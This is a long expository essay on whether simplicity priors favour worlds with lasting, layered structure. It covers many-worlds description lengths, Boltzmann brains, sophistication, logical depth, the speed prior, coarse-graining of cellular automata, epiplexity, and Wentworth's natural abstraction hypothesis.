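Quantum fluctuations then provide the first differences. Under the uncertainty principle, matter can't stay perfectly evenly spread, just as a pencil can't stay balanced on its tip forever. The early wavefunction therefore combines many arrangements of matter with tiny differences in density. Gravity amplifies these differences chaotically, because denser regions attract more matter. Eventually the wavefunction combines arrangements that look completely different, including some where the Earth forms here and others where it forms a meter further north.

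Decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings suppresses interference between branches, prevents anyone from seeing the Earth in two places. Tegmark notes that microwave photons from the early universe are enough to keep a bowling ball in a definite position, to within a small fraction of an atom's radius. An observer therefore sees one definite, complicated arrangement, but the whole wavefunction stays as symmetric as it was at the start because it includes planets in every position.

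Suppose a physicist measures the spins of a million silver atoms, each with an equal chance of being up or down. The Schrödinger equation produces a branch for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible records. A program for the whole wavefunction needs only the law, the starting state and the number of atoms, but a program for a typical branch also has to contain the record, which adds a million bits.

This effect doesn't depend on quantum theory. Tegmark (2010), in *Many Worlds in Context*, imagines a hospital that sedates a person, makes perfect copies and puts them in 1,024 identical rooms, each numbered with ten binary digits. A few sentences describe the whole procedure, and nothing in it is random. But each copy who steps outside sees ten digits that nobody could have told them in advance, and specifying any one copy takes ten bits.

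For the whole wavefunction, one simple moment is enough, just as it is under a reversible classical law. Ruthenis's precision argument doesn't apply here, because the Schrödinger equation preserves the distance between wavefunctions. A longer history therefore doesn't require more digits of the initial wavefunction. Tegmark makes a similar point, although he mistakenly writes that the number of digits needed to simulate a chaotic classical system grows exponentially with time, when it grows in proportion to time.

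A single branch is more like a world with injected noise. Its description gets longer with each quantum outcome, but the added length doesn't favor structured branches. As with typical digits, their share of the weight is about equal to their share of the quantum probability, which the law and starting state determine.

### Ćirković's reply

Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, replied that physics deals only with the information inside a branch, because an observer's data come from one branch or from a family of branches that separated recently. Ćirković compared Tegmark's wavefunction to the library in a Jorge Luis Borges story, where the shelves hold every possible book of a certain length. One sentence describes the whole library, but it's useless to readers, since specifying the book they want takes about as many letters as the book itself.

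Ćirković also argued that physics might not keep the whole simple, but some of his reasons are weaker than he suggests. He thought Tegmark's picture would face a problem if branches could affect each other. His example was a thought experiment by the physicist David Deutsch, in which two branches recombine after an intelligent quantum computer has recorded a measurement. But the Schrödinger equation predicts this recombination, so the law and the first state still generate everything. His other example was Stephen Hawking's proposal that black holes destroy information. That would make the law irreversible, but running it forward from a simple first state would still give a short description.

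Tegmark accepted that his argument would fail if quantum collapse were random, because each spin measurement would then add a bit to the description of the whole world. The length of that description therefore depends on whether random collapse occurs, which is unsettled, while the description of a single branch is long either way.

### Priors over observations

A description-length prior can weight programs that print an entire world or programs that print only what one observer sees. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction based on description lengths, takes the second approach.

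A program for an observer's data can still simulate a world, but it also has to locate the observer in it. By a rough estimate, picking out one cubic meter of the observable universe takes about 270 bits, and picking out one second of its history takes about 60 more. The program also needs instructions for reading data from the observer's senses or memory. It has to specify the quantum outcomes that affect those data but can leave out the rest, so it doesn't have to describe a whole branch.

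Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, goes further and doesn't assume a world at all. He represents an observer's state by a finite string of bits, x, that encodes all of the observer's memory and present observations. Let P(x) be, roughly, the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x if coin flips supply its program. The observer's next bit is then *a* with probability P(x*a*)/P(x). Müller treats this probability as a real chance, not just a degree of belief.

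He proves that for any computable probability rule μ, there is a probability of at least 2^−K(μ) that the observer's chances eventually settle on those given by μ. Observers are therefore relatively likely to end up with observations that follow a simple probabilistic law. To them, it will seem that a simple process in an external world produces what they see.

Müller also uses this to explain why the universe had a simple beginning. A short program starts the computer in a simple state, which becomes more complex as the program runs and takes in random bits. An observer who discovered the process and calculated backward would find that simple state, which Müller identifies with the low entropy of the early universe. But a short program can also produce an exact state that looks as disorderly as the digits of π, so a simple state doesn't have to have low entropy. Even where the explanation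 works, it accounts only for a simple beginning followed by growing complexity.

Müller's approach more strongly supports order that continues in the observations themselves. Suppose an observer has seen n ones in a row. For most values of n, the chance that the next bit is 0 is of the order of 1/n, because a program that breaks the pattern there has to encode n. After a million ones, that chance is very roughly one in a million.

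### Does the prior favor a real past over false memories?

Boltzmann brains are a test case for whether a prior over observations supports belief in an orderly past, because their memories would arise by chance. In a universe that lasts long enough near equilibrium, random fluctuations could produce far more brains than evolution does. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes regions of space with a limited number of ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, so an observer picked at random would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) objects that counting possible states isn't enough, because gravity affects which states are likely and may make brains much more likely to occur in star systems than as isolated fluctuations.

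Müller imagines a universe with one ordinary Bob, who remembers a long life on a planet, and 10^90 fluctuations that have exactly the same memories but are about to experience chaos. If every copy counts equally, Bob should expect chaos too.

Under a prior over observations, the number of copies of an observer doesn't matter by itself. Suppose Bob's memories fill a million bits. A short program could pick a fluctuation at random, but if fluctuations fill their memories with random bits, the one it picks matches Bob with a probability of 2^-1,000,000. A larger universe contains more matches, but it also contains proportionally more fluctuations that don't match, so this probability stays the same.

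A real life on a planet has regularities that make many of Bob's memories predictable from others. It might produce exactly his memories with a probability of 2^-600,000, compared with 2^-1,000,000 for a random fluctuation. Even if the program that locates Bob on the planet is 1,000 bits longer than the one that picks a random fluctuation, it has 2^399,000 times as much weight. The prior therefore strongly favors a past that explains the memories over one in which they arose by chance.

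Another program could search specifically for a fluctuation with Bob's memories. Müller dismisses this program because it would have to contain a full description of those memories. But the shortest description may use the planet's laws, in which case it takes little more than 600,000 bits. As with the row of ones, most of the extra bits then specify when the orderly record ends. For a million-bit memory, this makes the chance of sudden chaos roughly one in a million, or somewhat less. That is still small enough to reassure Bob, but much larger than it would be with a factor of 2^399,000.

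In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that a person who considers every sequence of observations equally likely must expect the next observation to be random, even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. They therefore don't see the number of Boltzmann brains as the real problem. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help if the person also considers every state of the universe equally likely, because that belief describes a universe at equilibrium and doesn't change over time.

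Ebtekar and colleagues then give the person a gigabyte of memory in a known state. The person can now record some measurements, but the entropy of their belief can never be more than a gigabyte (less than 10^-13 joules per kelvin) below the maximum. That reduction is far too small to justify belief in any large-scale structure. But under a prior that favors short programs, a little data can support a conclusion about a large pattern. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that physicists have no reason to judge a model of the universe by how many Boltzmann brains it predicts.

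Many cosmologists still count observers across the whole world. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) calculates how short the cycles of a repeating universe must be for ordinary observers to outnumber Boltzmann brains. *Realism about the external world* (2026), a collaboration between researchers who disagree, discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's principle that a person should give equal probability to being any observer whose situation seems the same from the inside, and notes that no shared experiment could test such a probability.

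*Algorithmic idealism* (2024), which develops Müller's approach, denies that "Am I a Boltzmann brain?" has a literal answer. It treats an observer as a state of information, which a planet and a fluctuation can both contain, and holds that the only meaningful question is what the observer will experience next. The more cautious *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) supports betting on an ordinary next experience, but says it would be too strong to claim that the Boltzmann brain problem has disappeared from cosmology.

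### Coarse agents

In *Are you more real if you're really forgetful?*, Ruthenis gives a further argument for lasting structure, based on observers. Ruthenis imagines two histories that differ only in whether a dog ran across someone's yard yesterday. The person's experiences differ while they remember the dog. If they forget it, and the dog had no other noticeable effects, they return to the same state in both histories. Ruthenis suggests that this person exists in both, and so has the combined weight of the two histories.

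Ruthenis calls such people coarse agents, because they keep only high-level information about the world. They can function only where the details they forget don't matter much, which requires high-level laws. Ruthenis argues that if coarse agents have more weight than agents who remember everything, an observer should expect to be a coarse agent and therefore to live in a world with layered structure.

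An agent that forgets details combines the weight of all the histories it can't tell apart, but this doesn't make its world more probable. Suppose a world has 1,024 equally likely histories. If its agents remember every detail, there are 1,024 possible agents, each with 1/1,024 of the world's weight. If they remember only three bits, there are eight possible agents, each with 1/8 of the weight. Each forgetful agent has 128 times as much weight as a precise one, but there are 1/128 as many of them, so the world's total weight is the same. Forgetting therefore gives a world no advantage over an equally simple one whose agents remember everything.

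The argument works better as a way to weigh evidence. Suppose one law leads to a particular three-bit memory in 1/8 of its histories, and an equally simple law leads to the same memory in 1/1,024 of its histories. Someone with that memory should favor the first law by 128 to 1. This favors worlds where the observer's state doesn't depend on fine details, but only once we take that state as given.

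One participant in the discussion illustrated the problem with a hundred copies of a prisoner in separate cells. A guard tells one copy that it will be shot the next day and offers to erase its memory of the warning. The copy accepts, reasoning that it could then be any of the hundred and would have a 99% chance of survival. It is shot the next day. Erasing the memory changes what the prisoner can know, but not how many prisoners die. Another participant pointed out that no theorem requires people to add up their copies. People may care about existing in many worlds, but that doesn't give them a reason to expect to be in one of those worlds.

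A third participant doubted that the dog's effects would disappear. Weather is chaotic, so a dog in the yard would eventually change it, and different weather would leave different memories. The histories could then merge only if the person also forgot these later differences. Some broad regularities, such as the seasons, would survive, but the histories would not merge as neatly as Ruthenis supposed.

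Müller's theorems don't settle the matter, because in his model an observer's state can only get longer. He acknowledges that his postulates don't deal properly with forgetting, and he leaves a better version to future work. Ruthenis's argument depends on a proper treatment of forgetting.

### Can agents survive without structure?

Ruthenis also argued that stable agents exist only in worlds with compressible dynamics. An agent is part of its world and has limited memory, so it can't store a complete record of what happens around it. If no shorter description of its surroundings works even approximately, the agent can't predict or navigate them and won't survive.

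In this argument, an agent needs regularities that it can find and use in time. One simple moment followed by disorder could satisfy the bit counts but not this argument, because the agent has to live through the later moments. A short law isn't enough either, because an agent that doesn't discover it may find its surroundings as unpredictable as coin flips.

But it may need very few of them. Wolfram, in *Observer Theory*, argues that even processes that can be fully predicted only by working through every step always contain some simpler aspects. An observer has to find those aspects and can ignore the rest. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule in the air, for example, but breathing requires only that the air's pressure and composition stay roughly constant.

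A participant who responded to Ruthenis doubted that current mathematics could prove the claim about survival in any useful form. Even in a chaotic environment, an agent might exploit high-level patterns that barely resemble human concepts. The participant also questioned whether John Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem would help. The theorem gives conditions under which the best possible controller must build a full model of its surroundings, but it assumes that the controller has to prepare for a wide range of possible tasks. An agent that faces only a few tasks could manage with a much less complete model. The survival argument therefore supports some usable regularity around an agent, but not the hierarchy of atoms, cells, organisms and markets that Ruthenis had in mind.

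### How far does selection reach?

Arguments from observers are restricted to the worlds, and the parts of worlds, in which someone exists to ask the question. This restriction alone requires very little of a world. Ruthenis gives the example of a conscious chess engine that sees only the moves of its games, and so would have no reason to think it was in our universe rather than any other where chess exists. We can infer less about the rest of a world from an observer's existence if that observer perceives and remembers less.

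We can also infer little about distant places from selection. Ćirković expected most quantum branches to contain no observers. In some, the early differences in density would be too small for galaxies to form, and in others so large that most matter would end up in giant black holes. Observers never see these branches, so their orderly surroundings are no evidence that order is common in the world as a whole.

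The past is different, but mainly because the prior favors a lawful past as the shorter explanation of the observer's memories. The same law and starting state may also produce stars and planets that nobody will ever see. In that case, the law is the reason to believe in this distant order, and the observer's existence adds no further evidence for it.

When one describes a single observer's view, a longer-lasting world gains no total weight from containing more observers. Suppose one world stays structured ten times as long as another and therefore contains ten times as many observers. Locating any one of them takes about 3.3 more bits, so each gets a tenth of the weight, and together they get the same total as the observers in the shorter-lived world. A rule that counted every observer equally would favor the longer-lasting world, but it would favor a world full of Boltzmann brains even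 more.

Selection does not constrain what happens after the last observer. Under one law, stars might keep forming forever, while under another, equally simple law, they might all burn out and their matter spread evenly through space. If both laws produce the same observations, selection gives no reason to prefer the one under which stars keep forming.

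## Would another measure of simplicity reward layered structure?

Kolmogorov complexity (K) counts every random digit in a history and ignores how long a program takes to run. Both features work against high-level structure. Such structure rarely shortens the description of typical initial digits, and when the initial digits are simple, it adds nothing to what a short law can compute from them. A participant in the discussion with Ruthenis asked why the argument used K instead of a measure that leaves out the noise, and Ruthenis replied that K was simply the default.

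### Leaving out the noise

The participant suggested the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic, which builds on the two-part description. Many sets A contain a given string x, and for some of them the total K(A) + log|A| is close to K(x). The minimal sufficient statistic is whichever of these sets has the shortest description. The length of that description is the sophistication of x:

soph(x) = the smallest K(A) for which x is in A and K(A) + log|A| ≤ K(x) + c,

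where c is a small allowance of extra bits. Sophistication counts the bits that describe x's regularities, but not the bits that pick x out from similar strings.

A string of a thousand zeros has low sophistication because A can contain only that string and still have a short description. A record of a thousand fair coin flips also has low sophistication, because A can be the set of all thousand-bit strings. For the biased coin that lands on 1 twice as often as on 0, sophistication is about 20 bits, which is enough to specify how many zeros and ones there are.

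Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, argue that a short random process almost always produces output of low sophistication. Let A be the set of all outputs about as probable as the actual output x. Describing A requires only the process and the length and rough probability of x. For a million-bit output of a 500-bit process, that description might take 550 bits. By the usual counting argument, most members of A have no description much shorter than their position in a list of A, so A meets the condition in the definition.

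Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, give a general version. If x is drawn at random from a distribution P, there is at most a 2^−c chance that x has a description more than c bits shorter than −log₂ P(x), even for a computer that already has P. They also show that highly sophisticated strings exist mathematically, but they consider it a philosophical question whether any occur in the real world.

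For a world with a short law, a simple starting macrostate and typical digits, A is the set of all histories that the law produces from that macrostate. Its description contains only the law, the macrostate and the number of steps. It doesn't need to mention crystals, organisms or markets, because the law already determines which starting states lead to them, as the participant who proposed the statistic also concluded. A law that fills its world with life and an equally long law that produces only gas therefore give their typical histories about the same sophistication.

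Coincidences are an exception. In the earlier example with 200 empty cells, the statistic has to include the 40 bits that encode this fact. But such coincidences are as unlikely here as they were in the precision argument.

If the initial digits are simple, K(x) is small, which also limits sophistication. Aaronson notes in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that the state of a deterministic system with a simple start has a sophistication of at most about log t bits after t steps.

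Sophistication would also make a poor prior. Nearly every thousand-bit string is about as unsophisticated as a thousand zeros, so a prior with weights of 2^−soph(x) would give almost all its weight to patternless strings. One could instead give each set A a weight of 2^−K(A) and divide that weight evenly among the set's members. Each history then gets 2^−(K(A) + log|A|) from every set A that contains it. Adding these up gives the description-length prior again, to within a constant factor.

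### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and his coauthors wanted to explain a pattern that one of them, the physicist Sean Carroll, had pointed out. The entropy of a closed system keeps rising, but its complexity seems to rise and then fall. Cream and coffee are easy to describe when they are in separate layers or completely mixed, but hard to describe while they are mixing.

Since sophistication stays low throughout, they used another measure, apparent complexity. This is the Kolmogorov complexity of a smoothed version of the state, which is essentially the length of its macrostate's description. They applied it to a simulated cup, a square grid with n cells on each side. At the start, cream fills the top half and coffee the bottom half. The grid then changes in one of two ways:

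- In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle. At each step, the program picks a neighboring pair of cream and coffee particles and swaps them.
- In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell. At each step, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction.

To smooth the state, the program replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it. It then sorted the averages into three shades: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. It compressed the resulting image with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. The size of the compressed file was the estimate of apparent complexity, and the compressed size of the original grid was the estimate of entropy.

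In both versions, entropy rose while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Aaronson and colleagues found that peak complexity grew in proportion to n, the width of the cup, and that the time to reach it grew in proportion to n², the number of cells.

Some of this complexity came from rounding. Where an average is near the border between two shades, tiny fluctuations push cells back and forth across it, and the compressed file has to record the result. In a second experiment, the program used seven shades and let a cell shift by one shade to match most of its row. This flattened the curve for the non-interacting version, but the interacting version still had a peak.

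Aaronson and colleagues then proved that the non-interacting cup never becomes complex. The expected number of cream particles in a cell starts at 0 or 1, and each step replaces it with the average of its four neighbors' values, so it never exceeds 1. If the left and right edges of the grid are joined, symmetry makes this expected number the same across each row. With blocks L cells wide and G shades, the chance that a given block's cream differs from its expected amount by more than one shade is less than 2e^(−L²/3G²), because the particles move independently. With ten shades and blocks 100 cells wide, the chance that any of a million blocks differs by that much is under one in a hundred million.

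If no block strays, shifting each block by at most one shade makes every row uniform. A program can then calculate the whole image from n and t, so the image's complexity is at most log n + log t plus a constant. For a cup 1,000 cells wide after a million steps, this bound is about 30 bits plus the constant.

Aaronson and colleagues had only simulation evidence that the interacting version becomes complex, and they left a proof as an open problem. Days after the paper appeared, the probability theorist Brent Werness found that the conjecture was false, as Aaronson explains in his blog post about *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*. A 2009 result by Thomas Liggett about randomly moving particles that can't share a cell implies that the interacting cup stays simple too. The peak in the data was probably a rounding effect that the correction had not fully removed.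 Aaronson still expected complexity to rise and fall in other systems. He suggested studying a tendril of cream whose tip wanders at random and leaves a trail, which might allow a proof.

The corrected result fits what happens in an unstirred cup. *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions* (2026) describes a cappuccino in which a boundary layer of intermediate browns widens until the whole cup has one color. It argues heuristically that macroscopic complexity rises from almost zero and then returns there. But it notes that horizontal movements average out, so the color depends mainly on height, and a smooth gradient takes few bits to describe. In a comment on Aaronson's earlier post, Carroll said that an isolated cup probably mixes this evenly, and that he had poked the coffee with a spoon to get the tendrils in his picture.

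The result also depends on the measure. *Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (2015) simulated a gas expanding from the left half of a box 100 cells wide. Its measure, based on how far a pattern departs from symmetry, rose and then fell when averaged over 100 runs.

The universe is a better example of structure rising and falling than the cup is. It began as a smooth, hot plasma, and it should end as a thin, even spread of particles after the last black holes evaporate, in about 10^100 years. Galaxies, stars and organisms exist only in between. Carroll added that complexity can grow, crash and grow again instead of following a smooth curve.

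A history can therefore have the most structure in the middle and almost none at either end, where its macrostates are simplest. A prior that favored low apparent complexity at every moment would prefer a world that stayed at one of those ends, such as a gas already at equilibrium. If the prior favored high apparent complexity instead, it would no longer be a simplicity prior, and it still wouldn't reliably select layered structure; a thousand randomly shelved books, for example, have a complicated macrostate but no hierarchy.

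Equilibrium doesn't always remove visible structure. In the Ising model, tiny magnets on a grid tend to line up with their neighbors. They all point the same way at zero temperature and in random directions at high temperatures. At a critical temperature in between, aligned patches of every size appear. Aaronson judged from a picture that the apparent complexity there is almost certainly large, though he had no proof. The patches would persist indefinitely, but only if something held the system at that temperature.

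Cosma Shalizi and colleagues proposed another measure, light-cone complexity, which applies to histories instead of single states. It is the amount of information that a point's past shares with its future. It is low if nothing varies or if everything is random, which seems to make it well suited to lasting structure, but it can also be high without such structure. Aaronson and colleagues point out that it would stay high in fully mixed coffee if only one particle moved at each step, because the past and future would then share almost the same random arrangement.

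### Counting running time

Charles Bennett defined a string's logical depth as the running time of the fastest program that prints the string and is at most a few bits longer than the shortest such program. A thousand zeros and a typical record of coin flips are both shallow, because a program can quickly print the zeros or copy the flips. A deep string has a short program that must run for a long time.

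Aaronson doubts that depth identifies visible structure, although it might seem to suit organisms, which take a long history to produce. For example, a program could describe swirling cream by listing each region's boundaries and filling the regions with random particles in the right proportions. The list might be long, but the program would run quickly, so the swirls needn't be deep.

A disordered state can be deep. Once a gas of a thousand molecules has filled its box, a description of its exact state can be about 1,000 bits shorter if it starts with all the molecules in the left half of the box, but the program then has to run the law forward to reach the current state. If no faster program is about as short, the mixed gas is deep even though its macrostate is trivial.

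Schmidhuber's speed prior, from *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, gives less weight to universes that take more time and memory to compute. It is defined using the fastest general method for computing all universes. Everything that this method can't compute within time t gets a total probability of 1/t.

The speed prior works against long-lasting order. Schmidhuber derives from it a probability of at most 2^−n that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it already has. The chance that it lasts roughly another 14 trillion years is then at most about one in a thousand, and the chance that it lasts until the last black holes evaporate is at most about 10^−90. The speed prior also implies that apparently random events, such as radioactive decay, come from a short, fast pseudorandom generator. If so, the initial digits would not be typical, and Ruthenis's precision argument would fail.

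This prior gives high-level rules little advantage. Schmidhuber shows that the best predictions come from minimizing Levin complexity, which is a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Running a law for 10^20 steps adds about 66 bits, whether the history is full of organisms or noise. A high-level shortcut that reduced the time to 10^10 steps would save only 33 bits, so it would help only if its extra instructions took fewer bits than that. A program that has to print every microstate can't use such a shortcut.

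### High-level rules under a strict limit

A strict limit on time or memory makes high-level rules much more valuable, as Conway's Game of Life illustrates. The game is played on a grid of live and dead cells, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbors. One small pattern, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

Suppose a program must output the position of a lone glider after four million steps on a grid of a million cells. Applying the low-level rule to every cell takes four trillion updates and enough memory to hold the grid. With the glider rule, the program divides the number of steps by four and adds the result to the starting coordinates, which takes memory for only a few numbers. The low-level rule implies the glider rule, so stating both lengthens the program, and minimizing K provides no reason to include the second. But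 a program limited to a million operations, or a thousand bits of memory, can't simulate the whole grid, so it needs some kind of shortcut.

Such shortcuts exist only if the large-scale behavior follows rules of its own. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for them in the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. They coarse-grained each row by grouping its cells into blocks of N and giving each block a single color. They accepted a coarse-graining only if a new rule, applied once to the coarse-grained row, always gave the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining.

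Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. These included rules from all four of Wolfram's classes of behavior: settling down, repeating, looking random, and producing localized structures that move and interact. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and color reversals. They suspect that larger blocks would work for these too, but they lacked the computing power to check.

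Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If we replace each group of three cells with one cell that is black only when all three are black, the resulting coarse row follows rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from their edges. A change to a small detail of the original row can spread without limit and never affect the coarse row. Each coarse update replaces nine original updates.

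Israeli and Goldenfeld give a reason to expect simple behavior at large scales. With blocks of four cells, a table listing the result after four steps for every combination of three neighboring blocks takes 16,384 bits to write out. But a short program can generate the table from the original 8-bit rule, so it must be highly regular. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a coarse-graining into two colors, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-color automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that nearly all cellular automata have coarse-grainings at a large enough scale, but their evidence is numerical.

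Some of these coarse rules describe very little. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and Israeli and Goldenfeld stressed in an earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), that even a universal automaton can have a coarse-graining. But one coarse version of rule 110 is a row that turns white after one step and stays white. It tracks a five-cell pattern that rule 110 never produces, so the pattern can appear only at the start. A reversible law has no such patterns, because every state has a predecessor. Most of the automata Israeli and Goldenfeld studied are irreversible, so their counts may overstate how common coarse-grainings are under reversible laws. They also never found a simple rule that became complex when coarse-grained. The results thus support orderly succession at large scales more than a hierarchy of rich levels.

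### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a version of sophistication for observers with limited time. Let X be random data, and let T be a limit on running time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, choose the one that minimizes

|P| + the average of log(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of X. The average of log(1/P(X)) is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer.

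A pseudorandom generator shows how much the time limit matters. It might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits that no fast program can tell from coin flips. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output has almost a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. They assume that secure pseudorandom generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

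Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity using neural networks as the programs. A network's predictions improve during training, and the total improvement gives a rough measure of how much structure it has learned. Their more careful method counts the bits needed to train a second network on samples from the first. The two estimates can differ several-fold but usually rank datasets similarly.

They tested three elementary automata by training networks to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color. The networks soon predicted this perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, one of the rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't coarse-grain, training made no progress. Entropy was close to its maximum, and epiplexity was almost zero. Rule 54 produces moving structures that collide.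 The networks kept improving slowly on this rule, and epiplexity was high and entropy moderate.

Finzi and colleagues also tested the Lorenz system, three equations whose chaotic solutions trace a shape like butterfly wings. They gave a network the starting state to ten bits and had it predict the state after a time in which small errors grow by a factor of e^30. That growth uses up about 43 bits of precision, so the starting state should be useless, and the network did no better than one that wasn't given it. But it still learned the butterfly shape reasonably well.

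That shape lasts after knowledge of the initial digits has become useless, so it is a good example of structure that survives chaos. But the Lorenz equations shrink volumes, drawing almost all starting states toward the butterfly. The laws of classical mechanics conserve volume, so an isolated system that follows them can't keep its structure this way.

### What would a time-bounded prior favor?

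The original objection to Ruthenis was that one simple state and a short law give every later state a short description. This is not true under a strict time limit. If the law scrambles the first state as thoroughly as a pseudorandom generator does, no program can compute a late state in time, and describing it takes about as many bits as it has cells. A late state gets a short description only if it has regularities that a fast program can use. Of these measures, the time-limited one comes closest to what Ruthenis wanted.

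But such a prior favors predictability rather than layering. Its weights depend on the sum of epiplexity and entropy, which is lowest for dull rules like rule 15. Rule 54's moving structures make its sum lower than rule 30's, but the program still needs many bits to describe how those structures behave. A prior that gave extra weight to high epiplexity would favor longer models, contrary to Occam's razor.

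The time limit also leaves the combined weight of patternless states unchanged, because a program that assigns equal probability to every arrangement of cells is both short and fast. Again, a single structured state has more weight than a single patternless one, but structured states together do not outweigh patternless states together.

The value of high-level rules also depends on how much computing power is available. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues asked networks to predict 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out the row after every fourth step. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity grew, presumably as the networks learned more about the moving structures. Past a certain budget, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly became better. Both the total description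 and the epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the network had learned to apply the simple low-level rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data at realistic budgets.

The particular limit used in a prior over worlds therefore has to be justified. Schmidhuber appeals to the constraints on whoever or whatever computes the universe, but nobody has any evidence about those constraints. A learner's own limits are easier to justify, but they determine which descriptions the learner can use and don't affect which worlds are likely to exist.

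## What follows for the natural abstraction hypothesis?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is about learners with limited time and memory. Its first claim is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away in space or time fits into a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself. Its second claim is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, which are also the objects and concepts that people use every day.

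A computer chip illustrates both claims. It contains an enormous number of moving electrons, but the voltages at certain points predict nearly everything about what the chip will do. An idealized logic circuit predicts almost as much with fewer variables. According to the second claim, an engineer from another planet who studied the chip would also describe it in terms of voltages and logic gates.

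The first claim is about our world, so observation can support it without any prior over possible worlds. We need such a prior only to decide whether to expect good summaries before we look, or in places and times that nobody has observed. Ruthenis hoped that simplicity would justify that expectation. The second claim requires the learner to prefer simplicity, because a mind with no bias toward patterns could not learn anything. But this bias can work in a world whose order is temporary, provided the mind learns while the order lasts.

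### How chaos leaves only a few useful quantities

Wentworth's main argument for the first claim starts with a row of billiard balls on a frictionless table. Each ball has radius R, and neighboring balls are a distance L apart. A player aims the first ball along the row but is off by a tiny angle Δθ. When this ball reaches the second, it is off-center by about LΔθ. The centers are 2R apart at the moment of impact, so the second ball leaves at an angle of about (L/2R)Δθ. Each further collision multiplies the error by the same factor, and after n collisions it is about

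(L/2R)^n Δθ.

If the balls are 6 centimeters wide and 60 centimeters apart, the factor is 10. An error of a billionth of a radian then grows to a tenth of a radian, or about six degrees, after eight collisions. Wentworth notes that errors grow even faster when the balls meet at random angles.

The player soon can't predict where any ball will be, but can still predict the total energy. Collisions between perfectly elastic balls conserve energy, so a player who knows it to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% after a million collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table also stay the same. For a gas, the corresponding quantities are energy, number of molecules and volume, which together determine the temperature and pressure.

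Since the law is reversible, the player's other information can't disappear. Wentworth explains that it becomes information about how the leading digits of the positions and velocities relate to digits too fine to measure. Similarly, if someone flips two coins and tells us only that they match, we know how the coins are related but not how either one landed.

Wentworth expects most dynamical systems to behave like this, conserving some quantities and scrambling the rest. The summary could still be large. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10^23 molecules, and a summary that left out only ten million variables would be too large to be useful. The summaries people find in practice are far smaller, but Wentworth says their size is an empirical question.

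This argument requires only chaotic dynamics and an observer with imperfect information. Structured histories don't have to be simpler than unstructured ones, and the argument works best for a gas at equilibrium, which has almost no structure. The observer must be unable to work out the fine digits, though an ideal learner could work them out if a short program generated them. But Wentworth points out that limited computing power can hide information just as chaos does, as a good pseudorandom generator shows. The argument can therefore apply to realistic minds even if the digits are simple.

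The argument also applies backward in time. Errors grow when calculating the past too, so one can learn almost nothing about the balls' distant past from their present positions, except the energy. In our world, one could learn much more from a video of the game, but explaining why such records exist requires something like the Past Hypothesis.

A later essay, *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, illustrates the loss of information without any physics. Its example is a function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, where a coin flip sets the output for each possible input. Suppose we know the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits. About 2^50 inputs are still possible, and almost exactly half of them give a 1. So the known bits give us, on average, less than 10^-15 bits of information about the output. Almost all functions are this sensitive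 to missing inputs, and the essay suggests that natural concepts correspond to the rare functions that are not.

But almost all functions also have no short description, so the count doesn't show that a simple physical law makes most large-scale quantities sensitive to small details. For billiard balls, the evidence for this sensitivity comes from the geometry of the collisions.

### What survives besides energy?

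Energy, volume and particle number leave out most of what people care about. A sealed box containing a tree has the same energy, volume and number of atoms before and after the tree rots. If chaos destroyed all other usable information, nobody could tell from the later state that there had been a tree.

A reader of Wentworth's argument raised a similar problem about people. Genes can have almost any effect, and noise doesn't erase them because cells keep copying them. People also protect their possessions with locked doors and laws. Wentworth replied that genes are good abstractions, since an abstraction can summarize a small part of a system. That is a fair reply, but it means chaos explains only which information disappears, and something else has to explain why the information in genes survives.

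Some information survives growth that looks chaotic. Another reader gave the example of 1,000 cells that double every hour, counted with an error of 1%. After ten hours there are 1,024,000 cells. The error has grown to 10,240 cells, more than ten times the original population, but it is still 1% of the total, so the count is still useful.

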